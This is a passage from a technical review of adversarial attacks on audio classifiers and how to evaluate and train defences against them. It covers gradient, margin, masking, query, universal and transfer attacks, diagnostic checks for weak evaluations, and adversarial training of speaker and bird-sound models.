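The Fourier factor is easy to check by hand. Take a window of four samples, x = (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1), with no taper. For the first non-zero frequency, the transform multiplies the samples by 1, −i, −1 and i and adds them up:

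$$X = (0.5 + 0.1) + i\,(0.1 - 0.2) = 0.6 - 0.1i, \qquad |X|^2 = 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37$$

The gradient of this power with respect to the four samples is (1.2, 0.2, −1.2, −0.2). To raise the power, a sign step of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the first two samples and subtracts it from the last two, giving (0.51, 0.21, −0.11, 0.09). The new transform is 0.62 − 0.12i and the new power is about 0.399. A linear estimate from the gradient gives 0.398, and the difference comes from the curvature of the square. An L2 step of the same length, 0.02, raises the power to about 0.405 because it puts most of the change into the first and third samples, where the gradient is six times as large in magnitude.

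The logarithm then divides the gradient by the energy already present, so quiet cells respond far more strongly than loud ones. Complete silence is an exception because the Fourier factor contains X itself. Where every sample in a window is zero, the gradient is also zero, and a sign step from the clean recording leaves those samples unchanged. PGD avoids this by starting from a random point.

Software for training neural networks computes such gradients automatically, as long as every stage runs inside it. Often one doesn't, because a separate program computes the features or the system compresses the recording first. A tester can rewrite the feature computation in differentiable form. For a step such as MP3 compression, whose output closely resembles its input, testers usually run the real step on the forward pass and treat it as having changed nothing when computing gradients on the backward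 pass. Carlini and Wagner used this method for their MP3-resistant speech examples, and observed that single gradient steps were probably wrong but that the errors averaged out. The same chain rule gives gradients for a filter's gains or a codec's internal features, if the attacker adjusts those.

### Why a spectrogram budget is a different budget

Attacking the spectrogram as an image would be simpler, but a limit on spectrogram cells allows different changes to the sound than a limit on waveform samples does. *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) used six image attacks in this way on environmental sound classifiers, keeping the perturbed values within the range of an 8-bit image.

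Suppose one frequency bin has magnitude 10 and another has magnitude 0.01, and a faint perturbation adds 0.09 to each, in phase. The loud bin rises to 10.09, a change of less than 0.1 dB, while the quiet one rises to 0.1, a change of 20 dB. A spectrogram attack limited to 1 dB per cell could not make the second change, even though it barely alters the waveform. The same limit would let the loud bin grow by 1.22, over thirteen times what the faint perturbation added. Raising the limit to 20 dB would allow the change to the quiet bin, but would also let the attacker multiply the loud bin by ten. Each kind of attack can therefore make changes that the other cannot, so a defence trained on one has not been trained on the other.

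Many perturbed spectrograms also match no possible recording. One second of sound has 16,000 samples, but its spectrogram has about 20,100 magnitudes (201 frequencies in each of about 100 windows). Because the windows overlap, the magnitudes constrain one another, and an attack that changes them independently will almost always produce a spectrogram that no waveform has. A 128 by 100 log-mel spectrogram has 12,800 values, fewer than the number of samples, so comparing the counts doesn't show that its perturbed versions are impossible. Some still are, because neighbouring mel bands share frequencies and power cannot be negative.

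To get a recording from a perturbed spectrogram, the attacker has to supply the missing phase. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of doing this in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. Combining an unperturbed Fourier spectrogram with the original recording's phase reproduced the recording at over 90 dB SNR. For mel spectrograms, they estimated the phase with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts it until the overlapping windows are consistent. Even without an attack, the resulting audio had an average SNR of only 8.7 dB, so it is hard to tell how much distortion an attack adds.

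Attacking the spectrogram and then converting it back to audio can still work on an undefended model. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked the spectrograms of a network that recognised four spoken words with 99% accuracy. They rebuilt the audio with Griffin-Lim, computed new spectrograms from it and fed these to the network, whose accuracy fell to zero. Recomputing the spectrograms matters because success on the edited ones does not show that the attack would work with a recording someone could submit.

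### The Carlini-Wagner margin

PGD usually tries to increase the training loss, normally cross-entropy, and this can fail on a very confident model. The model's final softmax layer turns raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. If the correct logit leads by 20 in a two-class model, the wrong class gets a probability of about two in a billion. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks by that factor, and if the software computes it as one minus the correct class's probability, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. A defence can shrink the gradient in this way without making the model any harder to fool.

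Carlini and Wagner dealt with the problem for images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) by working on the logits directly. For an untargeted attack on a clip with true label y, their objective is

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} Z_j(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside f is the margin by which the correct label leads. It falls steadily as the attack advances, however confident the model was at the start. Once the best wrong label leads by κ, f stops falling and the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. A binary search finds the smallest constant c that still gives a wrong label. In the image tests, cross-entropy was the worst of seven objectives and needed about three times as much distortion as the best.

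The advantage seems to hold for sound, though the most direct comparison is from speech recognition. When Carlini and Wagner replaced the recogniser's training loss with a margin for each character, the average distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB relative to the recording. The quieter examples worked reliably only when the recogniser used a simpler method to decode the text.

*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on five classifier networks, using 246 clips from 41 classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 99.5% of the time, with average SNRs between 46 and 56 dB depending on the network. FGSM succeeded 31% of the time with a much louder perturbation, at an SNR of 20 dB, and white noise at the same SNR succeeded 21% of the time. A defence tested only with FGSM would therefore face an attack not much more effective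 than noise.

The best value of κ depends on the purpose of the test. With κ = 0, the attack stops just across the decision boundary, and as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, a slight further change may undo it. This setting is right for measuring the smallest successful perturbation. A larger κ is better when the attack must still work after compression, added noise or a move to another model. It also increases distortion, so the tester should report the SNR at each setting.

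The margin is most useful for exposing defences that work by flattening the gradient. Pintor and colleagues describe one such defence, distillation. Its digit classifier appeared to keep 95% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, but it failed once attackers bypassed the softmax and used the logits. The margin can also replace cross-entropy inside PGD, which makes the two losses easy to compare at a fixed budget.

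### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound makes quieter sounds near it in frequency and time hard or impossible to hear. This is masking, and MP3 encoders use models of it to decide which details they can discard. An attacker can use the same models. They give a threshold θ for each frequency and moment of the recording, below which an added sound should go unheard, and the attack then adds a penalty for any excess:

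$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{t,k} \max\big(0,\; P_\delta[k,t] - \theta_x[k,t]\big)$$

Here P is the perturbation's power in decibels. The penalty is a function of the samples, so its gradient with respect to them can be computed in the same way as the classifier's. A common approach is to first find a perturbation that makes the classifier give a wrong label, then reduce the penalty while keeping the label wrong.

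The resulting perturbation is strongest in the loud parts of the recording, where the budget can be larger, and almost disappears in pauses, unlike the even hiss that an L-infinity attack produces. But a log-mel front end reacts least to added power in those loud time-frequency cells, so the attacker can add more power where each unit of it has less effect. Whether the larger budget outweighs the weaker response has to be tested for each classifier.

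A masked attack is useful for testing defences that remove faint, broadband noise or look for unusual energy in quiet passages. Testers should use listening tests rather than SNR to match it to other attacks. If the defence includes MP3 compression, they must compute the attack with the encoder in place, because the encoder is designed to discard or coarsen sound below the masking threshold.

### Attacks that only query the model

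A black-box attacker who can read the model's scores can use them to estimate the gradient. The attacker adds a small random signal u to the clip, subtracts the same signal from another copy, and compares the losses. Averaging over q such pairs gives

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where σ sets the size of the trial signals. This is the core of the method called NES. FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition, uses it.

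Estimating a gradient from queries is difficult because audio has so many samples. A one-second clip with 16,000 samples would take 32,000 queries per gradient if each sample were tested separately, at two queries each. Using 50 random pairs reduces this to 100 queries per step, but the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is only about √(50/16,000), or 0.06. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide written mainly for image research, notes that query attacks often need over 100,000 queries per example. Other attacks do not estimate a gradient. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier one that used a genetic algorithm and fooled a speech-command classifier 87% of the time. Some attacks need only the final label, but they take even more queries.

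Even when a tester has the weights, a query attack is a useful check on the white-box attack. It uses less information about the model, so it should nearly always do worse. If it breaks many clips that PGD could not, the gradients PGD used were misleading. A failed query attack is harder to interpret, because defences that add randomness can also disrupt its gradient estimate. With 16,000 dimensions and a modest number of queries, such a failure is weak evidence of robustness.

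### One signal for many clips

Every attack so far computes a new perturbation for each recording. A universal perturbation is a single signal that fools the classifier when added to most recordings, including ones the attacker has never heard. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such signals for images, and in 2018 Carlini and Wagner asked whether they existed for audio.

Abdoli's team answered the question for classifiers the next year, using two methods. The first, a greedy method adapted from the image work, goes through the clips one at a time. Whenever the current signal fails to fool the classifier on a clip, the method adds the smallest further change that works and trims the total back to the budget. The second, their own, minimises the signal's loudness plus a Carlini-Wagner penalty over batches of 100 clips. They attacked five raw-waveform networks, building each signal from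 1,000 clips of city sounds and testing it on 874 others.

Untargeted signals computed with the penalty method changed the label of 83% to 92% of the test clips, at average SNRs between 19 and 30 dB. Those computed with the greedy method changed 41% to 89%. The penalty signals were 2 to 6 dB louder for four of the five networks, so some of their advantage came from loudness. On the fifth network, the penalty signal was quieter and more successful. Targeted signals succeeded on 85% to 97% of clips.

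At 18 dB, a signal computed from only one recording still fooled one of the networks about 70% of the time. Another attack cut the accuracy of the winning model from a speech-command competition to 19%. Listeners could hear the added noise but still recognised the original sounds. The signals did not work well when played through a loudspeaker.

Playing a signal on a loop adds a timing problem, since the attacker doesn't know when the recording will start. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022), Coda, Clymer and colleagues shifted the signal by a random amount at every training step. On ten spoken commands at 10 dB SNR, the resulting signal fooled the classifier 30% to 37% of the time at any offset. A signal trained without the random shifts succeeded 35% of the time when it lined up with the recording and less than 15% of the time when it didn't. Anyone using a universal signal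 as a test should therefore score it at several offsets.

A universal signal needs no further computation for each new clip, so it suits tests of live systems, where the attacker has no time to compute anything. It is a poor measure of the worst case, because a per-clip attack with the same budget could always choose the universal signal. If the universal signal fools the classifier on clips where PGD failed, PGD has not searched its allowed perturbations properly.

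### Transfer between waveform and spectrogram models

An attacker without access to the target can compute the perturbation on a substitute, or surrogate, model. With audio, the surrogate may take a different kind of input from the target.

Koerich's team applied FGSM and an iterative version of it to Fourier spectrograms of music, rebuilt the audio with the original phase and fed it to a network that takes raw samples as input. The network's accuracy on ten genres fell from 78% to 28% under FGSM and to 33% under the iterative attack. However, the perturbations were loud, at about 15 and 20 dB SNR, and all four listeners noticed differences. The team did not test random noise at the same levels, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the computed pattern.

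Subramanian and colleagues used much fainter perturbations and found almost no transfer. Examples computed on four log-mel networks fooled a raw-waveform network at most 0.2% of the time. Examples computed on the raw-waveform network fooled the log-mel networks between 0.6% and 3% of the time, and the rate between pairs of log-mel networks reached 10%. The low rates are partly a result of the attack method, which stops close to the surrogate's decision boundary and so produces examples that are unlikely to transfer.

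Transfer also depends on the type of spectrogram. Esmaeilpour and colleagues found less transfer between networks trained on cepstral coefficients, a further compressed form of the log-mel grid, than between networks trained on Fourier or wavelet spectrograms. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) reports the same result, and the most transfer with wavelet spectrograms.

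A 2025 method attacks both kinds of model at once. Tian, Long and colleagues, in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, call it the Adaptive Inter-domain Ensemble. It combines the logits of a waveform model and a spectrogram model,

$$Z(x) = \eta\, Z_{\text{wave}}(x) + (1-\eta)\, Z_{\text{spec}}(F(x))$$

where F is the front end, and sends the gradient of the combined loss back to the samples. With equal weights, the waveform model tended to dominate. At every step, the method therefore makes three trial moves, one against each model alone and one against the pair. It compares the resulting output probabilities by cosine similarity. Let ρ be the spectrogram model's similarity to the pair divided by the waveform model's. The new weight is

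$$\eta = \frac{e^{k(\rho-1)}}{1+e^{k(\rho-1)}}, \qquad k = 3$$

If the waveform model dominates and ρ is 0.9, η drops from 0.5 to about 0.43, and the spectrogram model gains influence.

The surrogates were two ResNet-18 networks, one for each type of input. Tian's team tested the perturbations on 12 models, using 1,000 one-second clips of city sounds that every model had classified correctly. The L-infinity budget was 0.01, which for a clip with an RMS of 0.05 allows noise only 14 dB below the recording. The table gives the success rates for the basic version of the attack, which takes ten steps with momentum.

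| Target models | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform surrogate | 96% | 97% |
| Spectrogram surrogate | 74% | 90% |
| Four other waveform models | 44% | 44% |
| Four other spectrogram models | 43% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained waveform model | 6% | 7% |
| Adversarially trained spectrogram model | 5% | 6% |

The adaptive attack's average success rate was 46.5% across the six waveform models and 47.7% across the six spectrogram models. These averages include the surrogates, on which it is an ordinary white-box attack. Adaptive weighting barely helped on the non-surrogate waveform models. Most of the gain on the non-surrogate spectrogram models came from a ResNet-50, a close relative of the surrogate, where success rose from 56% to 69%. Success on the Audio Spectrogram Transformer rose only from 28% to 29%.

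Attacking both kinds of model at once matters more than the weighting. In the opening comparison, an attack computed on the waveform surrogate alone succeeded 96% of the time on waveform input and 19% on spectrogram input. An attack computed on the spectrogram surrogate alone succeeded 89% of the time on spectrogram input and 24% on waveform input. These numbers appear in a chart as averages, but the chart's ensemble results match those for the two surrogates, so the numbers probably describe only the two ResNet-18 networks.

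With this method, a tester can use one set of files to test classifiers with either kind of input, including those that hide their gradients. The low rates on the adversarially trained models are encouraging, but those models may just differ more from the surrogates, so a direct attack on them is still needed.

### Signs of a badly run attack

A failed attack often leaves traces. The table lists the main ones, drawn largely from the 2019 guide and from Pintor's team, who turned six of them into automatic checks.

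| Sign | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Success does not rise with the budget | Misleading gradients | Margin loss, query attack |
| One step of FGSM beats PGD | Bad step size or misleading gradients | Several step sizes, random starts |
| Doubling the number of steps still raises success | The search stopped early | More steps |
| The gradient is zero or missing | Saturated softmax, silence, a step outside the software | Logits, random start, a differentiable substitute |
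| Random noise or a transferred example breaks clips that PGD cannot | Poor search | Start PGD from that example |
| The attack beats the bare classifier but not the defended one | The search ignored the defence | Include the defence in the gradient |
| A wrong label appears during the search but not at the end | The program returned the last attempt | Keep the best attempt |
| Success vanishes after saving the file | Rounding or clipping | Score the reloaded file |

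A simple test for the first sign is to set the budget to 1, which on the waveform scale used here lets the attacker subtract the whole recording and leave silence. A deterministic classifier gives all silent clips of the same length the same label, so its accuracy at this budget cannot exceed the share of clips that carry that label. If the accuracy measured under PGD is higher, the search has missed attacks that exist.

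Whether an attack has converged needs a separate test. Pintor and colleagues flag an attack as not converged if the last ten steps brought more than 1% of the total improvement in the loss. One image defence had appeared to keep 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, and the check showed that the attack had stopped too soon. More steps do not always help, though. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) ran PGD with momentum on image classifiers for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, and the loss levelled off below that achieved by a version that adjusts its step size automatically. That version is part of AutoAttack, a standard suite of image attacks. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes the suite as running this version with two losses, alongside two other attacks.

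Another check tests whether the loss changes erratically near the input. It draws 100 random points within a very small radius of the input and raises a flag if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. The average difference was about 2% or less for image models with usable gradients, and over 40% for two defences with erratic gradients. The radius would need resetting for audio, because its value of 0.001 in the L2 norm, spread over 16,000 samples, is about a quarter of one step of 16-bit sound.

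Pintor et al. found a programming fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries, which returned the last attempt instead of the best one. A tester can fix this by recording every attempt and keeping the one that works. None of these checks can prove that no stronger attack exists.

At a budget of 0.002, or about 65 steps of the 16-bit scale, rounding does little harm. Clipping matters most for loud recordings. If a sample is already at 1, clipping removes any upward change, and if the search clips inside the loss, the gradient there is zero and gives no way to correct the change. Carlini and Wagner's image attack avoids this by optimising a free variable w and computing the attacked value from it with a hyperbolic tangent. For audio on the scale used here, x + δ = tanh(w), which always stays between −1 and 1.

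## Adversarial training and the attacks it carries over to

Adversarial training runs an attack during training and trains the classifier on the perturbed audio it generates. The classifier trains only on perturbations that this attack can produce, so any resistance to other kinds is a by-product.

The speaker identifier of Jati and colleagues is an early example on raw speech. It is a small network, with eight convolutional layers and 219,000 weights, and its data are 100 hours of read English from the LibriSpeech corpus. To defend it, the team minimised a mixture of the loss on clean recordings and the loss on attacked ones:

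$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-w)\,L(\theta, x, y) + w \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

They set w to 0.5 and ε to 0.002. With w at 1, this is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues.

### The training loop

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so PGD stands in for it. For each batch of recordings, the trainer does four things:

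1. Hold the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps on the samples to raise the loss.
2. Put the attacked recordings together with an equal number of clean ones.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the mixed loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights and throw the perturbations away.

Old perturbations are of little use, because the trainer computed them against weights that have since changed.

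The third step treats δ as fixed when computing the gradient, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this if δ is the worst perturbation in the allowed set, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the ordinary gradient at that δ. If the search stops before finding the worst perturbation, the update lowers the loss at a different one and may not reduce it at the most damaging ones.

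A thorough search takes a lot of computation. Ten PGD steps require ten gradient computations on a clip before the one that updates the weights, so a batch in which every clip is attacked takes about eleven times as much computation as a clean one. Jati's team did not have the computing resources for more than ten steps.

Two versions of the training that needed less compute failed. Training with a single FGSM step per batch gave no protection against 100 steps of PGD. A network can learn to resist a one-step attack by changing its loss surface so that the gradient at the clean recording points in a harmless direction, while worse perturbations remain close by. Training with random white noise of the same scale raised clean accuracy by one point, to 95%, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17% and accuracy under PGD stayed at zero.

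### What carries over within the budget

If Mądry's team is right that other gradient-based attacks do little better than PGD within the same perturbation limit, a PGD-trained model should hold up about equally well whichever loss an attack uses and however it takes its steps.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested this on audio with a wider range of attacks. They used LibriSpeech recordings of 251 speakers and a convolutional network similar to the one Jati's team used. They trained it with the same budget of 0.002 and ten-step PGD, but for 300 epochs instead of 30. They saved every attacked clip as a 16-bit file before scoring it. The table gives accuracy on 2,887 test recordings for most of their attacks.

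| Attack | Difference from the training attack | Undefended | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | None | 0% | 58.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | More steps | 0% | 53.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner margin, 100 steps | Objective, more steps | 0% | 55.6% |
| FGSM | One step | 19.6% | 75.2% |
| FAKEBOB | Queries, estimated gradient | 0.4% | 85.6% |
| SirenAttack | Queries, no gradient | 0.4% | 86.7% |
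| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Norm, no cap on size | 0% | 0% |
| Kenansville | Signal processing of the speech | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The six attacks from ten-step PGD down to SirenAttack all stay within the limit of 0.002, and their order is the one expected from the argument. None did more damage than 100 steps of PGD. Changing the objective to the margin made the attack slightly weaker, and the two query attacks left about 86% of recordings correctly classified. Those two high figures are weak evidence about the defence, because the query attacks had less information and stopped as soon as they found a wrong label. A model that resists PGD was already likely to resist them.

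Even the PGD figure was slightly too high. Chen and colleagues tried smaller steps on a subset of 1,000 recordings, and the accuracy of the PGD-trained model under 100 attack steps levelled off at 47.0% once the step size was a fortieth of the budget. Their main table used steps of a fifth of the budget. Jati and colleagues used the same fraction, so their 43% accuracy under the same attack may also be somewhat too high.

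The argument covers only perturbations in the allowed set, and it depends on two further conditions. First, the inner search must come close to the worst case, which a single FGSM step did not. Second, low loss on attacked training recordings must carry over to attacked recordings that were not in the training set, which the min-max objective does not guarantee.

### The L2 attack, and whether the comparison is fair

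Jati's team found that PGD training was the best defence they tried at every attack strength, but the trained model was only 9% accurate against the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. They suggested that training within an L-infinity limit had probably not prepared the model for an L2 attack.

This comparison should measure how large the perturbation has to be, which a defence can change, rather than accuracy. The L2 attack has no cap on perturbation size, so a good enough search will eventually find a wrong label on almost any classifier, robust or not. The 9% accuracy is the share of clips on which the search failed. A better-tuned search could bring it to zero without the model being any weaker, and in the later study it was zero.

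On that measure, the training did carry over to the L2 attack. Chen and colleagues report that the attack fooled the undefended model at an average SNR of 55.9 dB, but fooling the PGD-trained model took a perturbation with almost nine times the amplitude, at an average SNR of 37.0 dB. Jati and colleagues did not give the SNR separately for each model, so their figures cannot show this effect.

But PGD training protects less well against L2 perturbations than against perturbations within its own limit. The L2 perturbations that defeated the trained model had, on average, about half the amplitude of PGD's at 0.002, yet they succeeded on every recording, while PGD at that limit left about half of the recordings correctly classified. On the recordings where PGD failed, the L2 attack presumably changed some samples by more than 0.002, a larger change than any used in training.

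A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the samples and the correct label leads by 1 on a one-second clip. The worst L-infinity perturbation cuts that lead by the L-infinity limit times the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst L2 perturbation cuts it by the L2 limit times the square root of the sum of squared weights. In this example, the L-infinity limit is 0.002 and the L2 limit is 0.1, which puts the L2 perturbation 36 dB below a recording with an RMS level of 0.05.

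| Classifier | Lead lost to L-infinity attack | Lead lost to L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples with weight 1.5 each | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 samples with weight 0.06 each | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The first classifier withstands the L-infinity attack and fails under the L2 attack, and the second does the opposite. Training within an L-infinity limit penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours the first classifier. Networks often behave roughly linearly near a given recording, so PGD training could leave them open to concentrated changes for the same reason.

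Kenansville, the last attack in the table, succeeded on nearly every recording before and after adversarial training. It alters the speech by signal processing and needs only the classifier's decision. It is allowed different kinds of changes from PGD, but its changes were also far more audible. On another speaker model, Chen's team measured an average SNR of 8.7 dB and a PESQ of 1.9 for Kenansville, against 31.3 dB and 2.7 for PGD. The training gave no protection against Kenansville at that strength, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its size.

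### Two attack objectives on bird sounds

An attack can also be new because it pursues a different goal under the same limit. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025, since revised) trained each classifier against attacks with one of two goals and tested it against both.

They trained on curated recordings that typically feature one bird at a time, and tested on continuous recordings from fixed microphones at seven sites, with background noise and several species calling at once. Their two networks share a backbone, a large convolutional network that turns the log-mel spectrogram into an embedding, which is a grid of 8 by 19 vectors. One network has an ordinary output layer. The other follows the design of *AudioProtoPNet* (2024), which compares each vector with learned prototypes for every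 species and scores each species by its best matches.

An output-space attack raises the classification loss, as PGD normally does. An embedding-space attack ignores the labels and turns the embedding vectors away from their clean directions. It maximises

$$D = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big(1 - \max\big(0,\, \cos(z_p, z'_p)\big)\Big)$$

where P is the number of positions in the grid, and z and z′ are the clean and attacked vectors at position p.

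For training, the team adapted TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and added a perturbation of the weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x),\, y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),\, f_{\theta+v}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean recordings. The second comes from TRADES and penalises any difference between the outputs for the attacked and the clean recording, whatever the true label. With λ at 1, the two terms count equally. The small change v to the weights is chosen to maximise the loss, and is at most 0.5% of the size of the weights in each layer. Training then has to find weights that keep the loss low even after such a change, which tends to narrow the gap between robustness on training recordings and on new ones, a gap the plain min-max objective does not address.

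To save time, the team computed δ with a single FGSM step, at a budget of 0.1 in either space. They tested with ten steps of PGD from one random start.

### What the bird-sound scores mean

The study scores each model by comparing its performance under attack, a, with its clean performance, c. Both are class mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks clips that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species. The score and its inverse are

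$$\mathrm{PRS} = \min\big(e^{\,1 - c/a},\, 1\big), \qquad \frac{a}{c} = \frac{1}{1 - \ln \mathrm{PRS}}$$

A score of 0.56 therefore means that the model kept 1/(1 + 0.58), or about 63%, of its clean performance. Scores near zero make the loss look larger than it is, since a score of 0.02 still means 20% and one that rounds to 0.00 can mean up to 16%. The published scores are averages over seven test sets, so the converted figures below are approximate.

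| Attack on the prototype network | Ordinary training | Embedding-space training | Output-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space, 0.01 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| Embedding-space, 0.05 | 20% | 29% | 63% |
| Embedding-space, 0.1 | under 16% | 18% | 49% |
| Output-space, 0.001 | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Output-space, 0.01 | 22% | 29% | 35% |
| Output-space, 0.05 | under 16% | under 16% | under 16% |

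Surprisingly, training on output-space attacks gave better protection against embedding-space attacks of 0.05 than training on embedding-space attacks did. The second row shows scores of 0.56 and 0.09 respectively. With the ordinary output layer, the difference was in the same direction but smaller (0.27 and 0.12).

This partly fits the argument of Mądry's team. At every strength, output-space attacks damaged every model more than embedding-space attacks did, so a model that has learned to resist the stronger attack should also resist the weaker one. The reverse does not follow, and embedding-space training did little against output-space attacks.

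That resistance is limited, as the last row shows. At 0.05, half the budget used in training, output-space attacks brought every model close to zero on the study's scale. Both attacks had the same perturbation limit, so the embedding-space attack failed to find harmful perturbations that existed within it. The 63% therefore reflects that attack's weakness as much as the model's strength. Training with a single FGSM step may explain the limited resistance, as it did for the speaker identifier, but weight perturbation and TRADES change the training enough that only a run with multi-step PGD would show whether it does.

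Embedding-space training was also handicapped because the attacked and clean embeddings are identical at the clean recording. D is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero, so a single step has no direction to follow. Heinrich and colleagues add slight random noise to the weights while computing the perturbation, which separates the two embeddings and gives a usable gradient. But the direction then depends partly on the noise, so the step may land far from the worst perturbation. PGD in the tests did not have this problem, because it started from a random point and took ten steps.

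A third attack, which neither training method had used, was designed to pull the embedding towards a randomly chosen prototype of the network. At a budget of 0.1, the output-trained model again did best, keeping 60% of its clean performance, compared with 43% for the embedding-trained model and about 37% for the ordinarily trained model.

### How large the spectrogram changes were

All these perturbations changed the spectrogram, and none was converted back to a waveform. The budget applies after normalisation, which subtracts a mean of −13.369 from each cell and divides by a standard deviation of 13.162. If the cells are in decibels, a budget of 0.1 lets each cell change by up to 0.1 × 13.162, or about 1.3 dB.

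The figure of 1.3 dB relies on the inference that the cells hold decibels, since neither Heinrich and colleagues nor the description of preprocessing in *AudioProtoPNet* gives the unit. The inference is fairly safe. The code published with a related model, DBD-research-group's *ConvNext (trained on XCL from BirdSet)*, converts power to decibels before it normalises, though with a different mean and standard deviation. The size of the numbers also suggests decibels. If the cells held natural logarithms of power, a standard deviation of 13.162 would correspond to 57 dB, an implausibly wide spread for recordings of this kind.

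On that reading, the output-space attack at 0.05 changed each spectrogram cell by at most 0.7 dB, or about 16% of its power, and still destroyed most of the performance. That is worrying, but a limit on spectrogram cells allows different changes from a limit on samples, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do with a loudspeaker or a sound file. The study therefore gives evidence of transfer between two objectives within one spectrogram limit, but none about waveform attacks.

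Adversarial training improved clean performance, which is unusual. Average precision over the seven sites rose from 0.38 to 0.42 for the prototype network with output-space training, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the other. In the speaker experiments, clean accuracy had fallen by two to three points. The bird models were tested on recordings that sound quite unlike the training data, and the perturbations may act as augmentation that helps with this mismatch. The gains tended to be larger where the mismatch was larger, with rank correlations of 0.43 for output-space and 0.75 for embedding-space training, but seven sites are too few for either correlation to be reliable.

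Two design choices limit what we can conclude from the robustness scores. The team picked the training budget of 0.1 because it gave the best clean results on a validation site, so another budget might have protected the models better. They also trained each model five times but evaluated only the run with the lowest validation loss, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance, though the gap between 0.56 and 0.09 is unlikely to be.

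### Training on several families at once

If training on one family leaves others open, the obvious remedy is to train on more of them. Tramèr and Boneh set out two ways of doing this for images. With k families, each with its own allowed set 𝒮ᵢ, the trainer can minimise the worst loss or the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

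Suppose an L-infinity attack on a clip gives a loss of 2.0 and an L2 attack gives 0.5. Under the worst-case rule, the network trains only on the L-infinity version, while under the average rule it trains on both with equal weight. The worst-case rule suits a defender who cares about union accuracy. The average rule keeps every attack family in training, but uses some of that training on families the model may already handle.

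The worst-case rule is sensitive to how well the budgets match. If the L-infinity budget is too generous, the rule will select that attack nearly every time, and the model will learn almost nothing about L2 perturbations. A defender therefore has to match the attacks' strengths before training, for much the same reasons that a tester has to match them before scoring.

Both rules require running every attack on every clip, so the computation grows with the number of attack families. Three families at ten steps each take 30 gradient computations per clip, plus one to update the weights. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) proposed a method for images that builds a single perturbation instead. At each step, it tries one move for each norm and keeps the move that raises the loss most. The moves share a gradient, so most of the extra computation is spent comparing them.

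Training against more families of perturbation usually gives less protection against each. Tramèr and Boneh found that image models trained on several kinds of perturbation were less robust to each kind than models trained on that kind alone. An attacker can also combine families, for instance by adding half an L-infinity perturbation to half an L2 perturbation, and the sum may lie outside both sets of allowed perturbations.

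Training on more than one attack can add very little protection against unseen attacks, as Kang and colleagues found when they trained image models on L-infinity and L2 perturbations together. Two norms of added noise may be too similar for training on both to help much against attacks that warp the image or add snowflakes. This result doesn't settle whether training on added noise and, say, filters would do more for an audio classifier, since those families have less in common.

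On audio, Chen's team tried adding Kenansville to the training of their speaker identifier. Accuracy under Kenansville did not improve, and clean accuracy fell considerably. They suggest that accuracy under attack did not improve because Kenansville stops close to the decision boundary, so its examples approximate the inner maximum poorly. They suggest that clean accuracy fell because the distortion is so heavy that learning from it may harm the recognition of ordinary speech. If they are right, adding an attack family to training requires an attack that searches that family thoroughly at a moderate strength, not just one that produces examples. An attack with adjustable gains or features can supply a gradient for this search, but one that uses only the final decision cannot.

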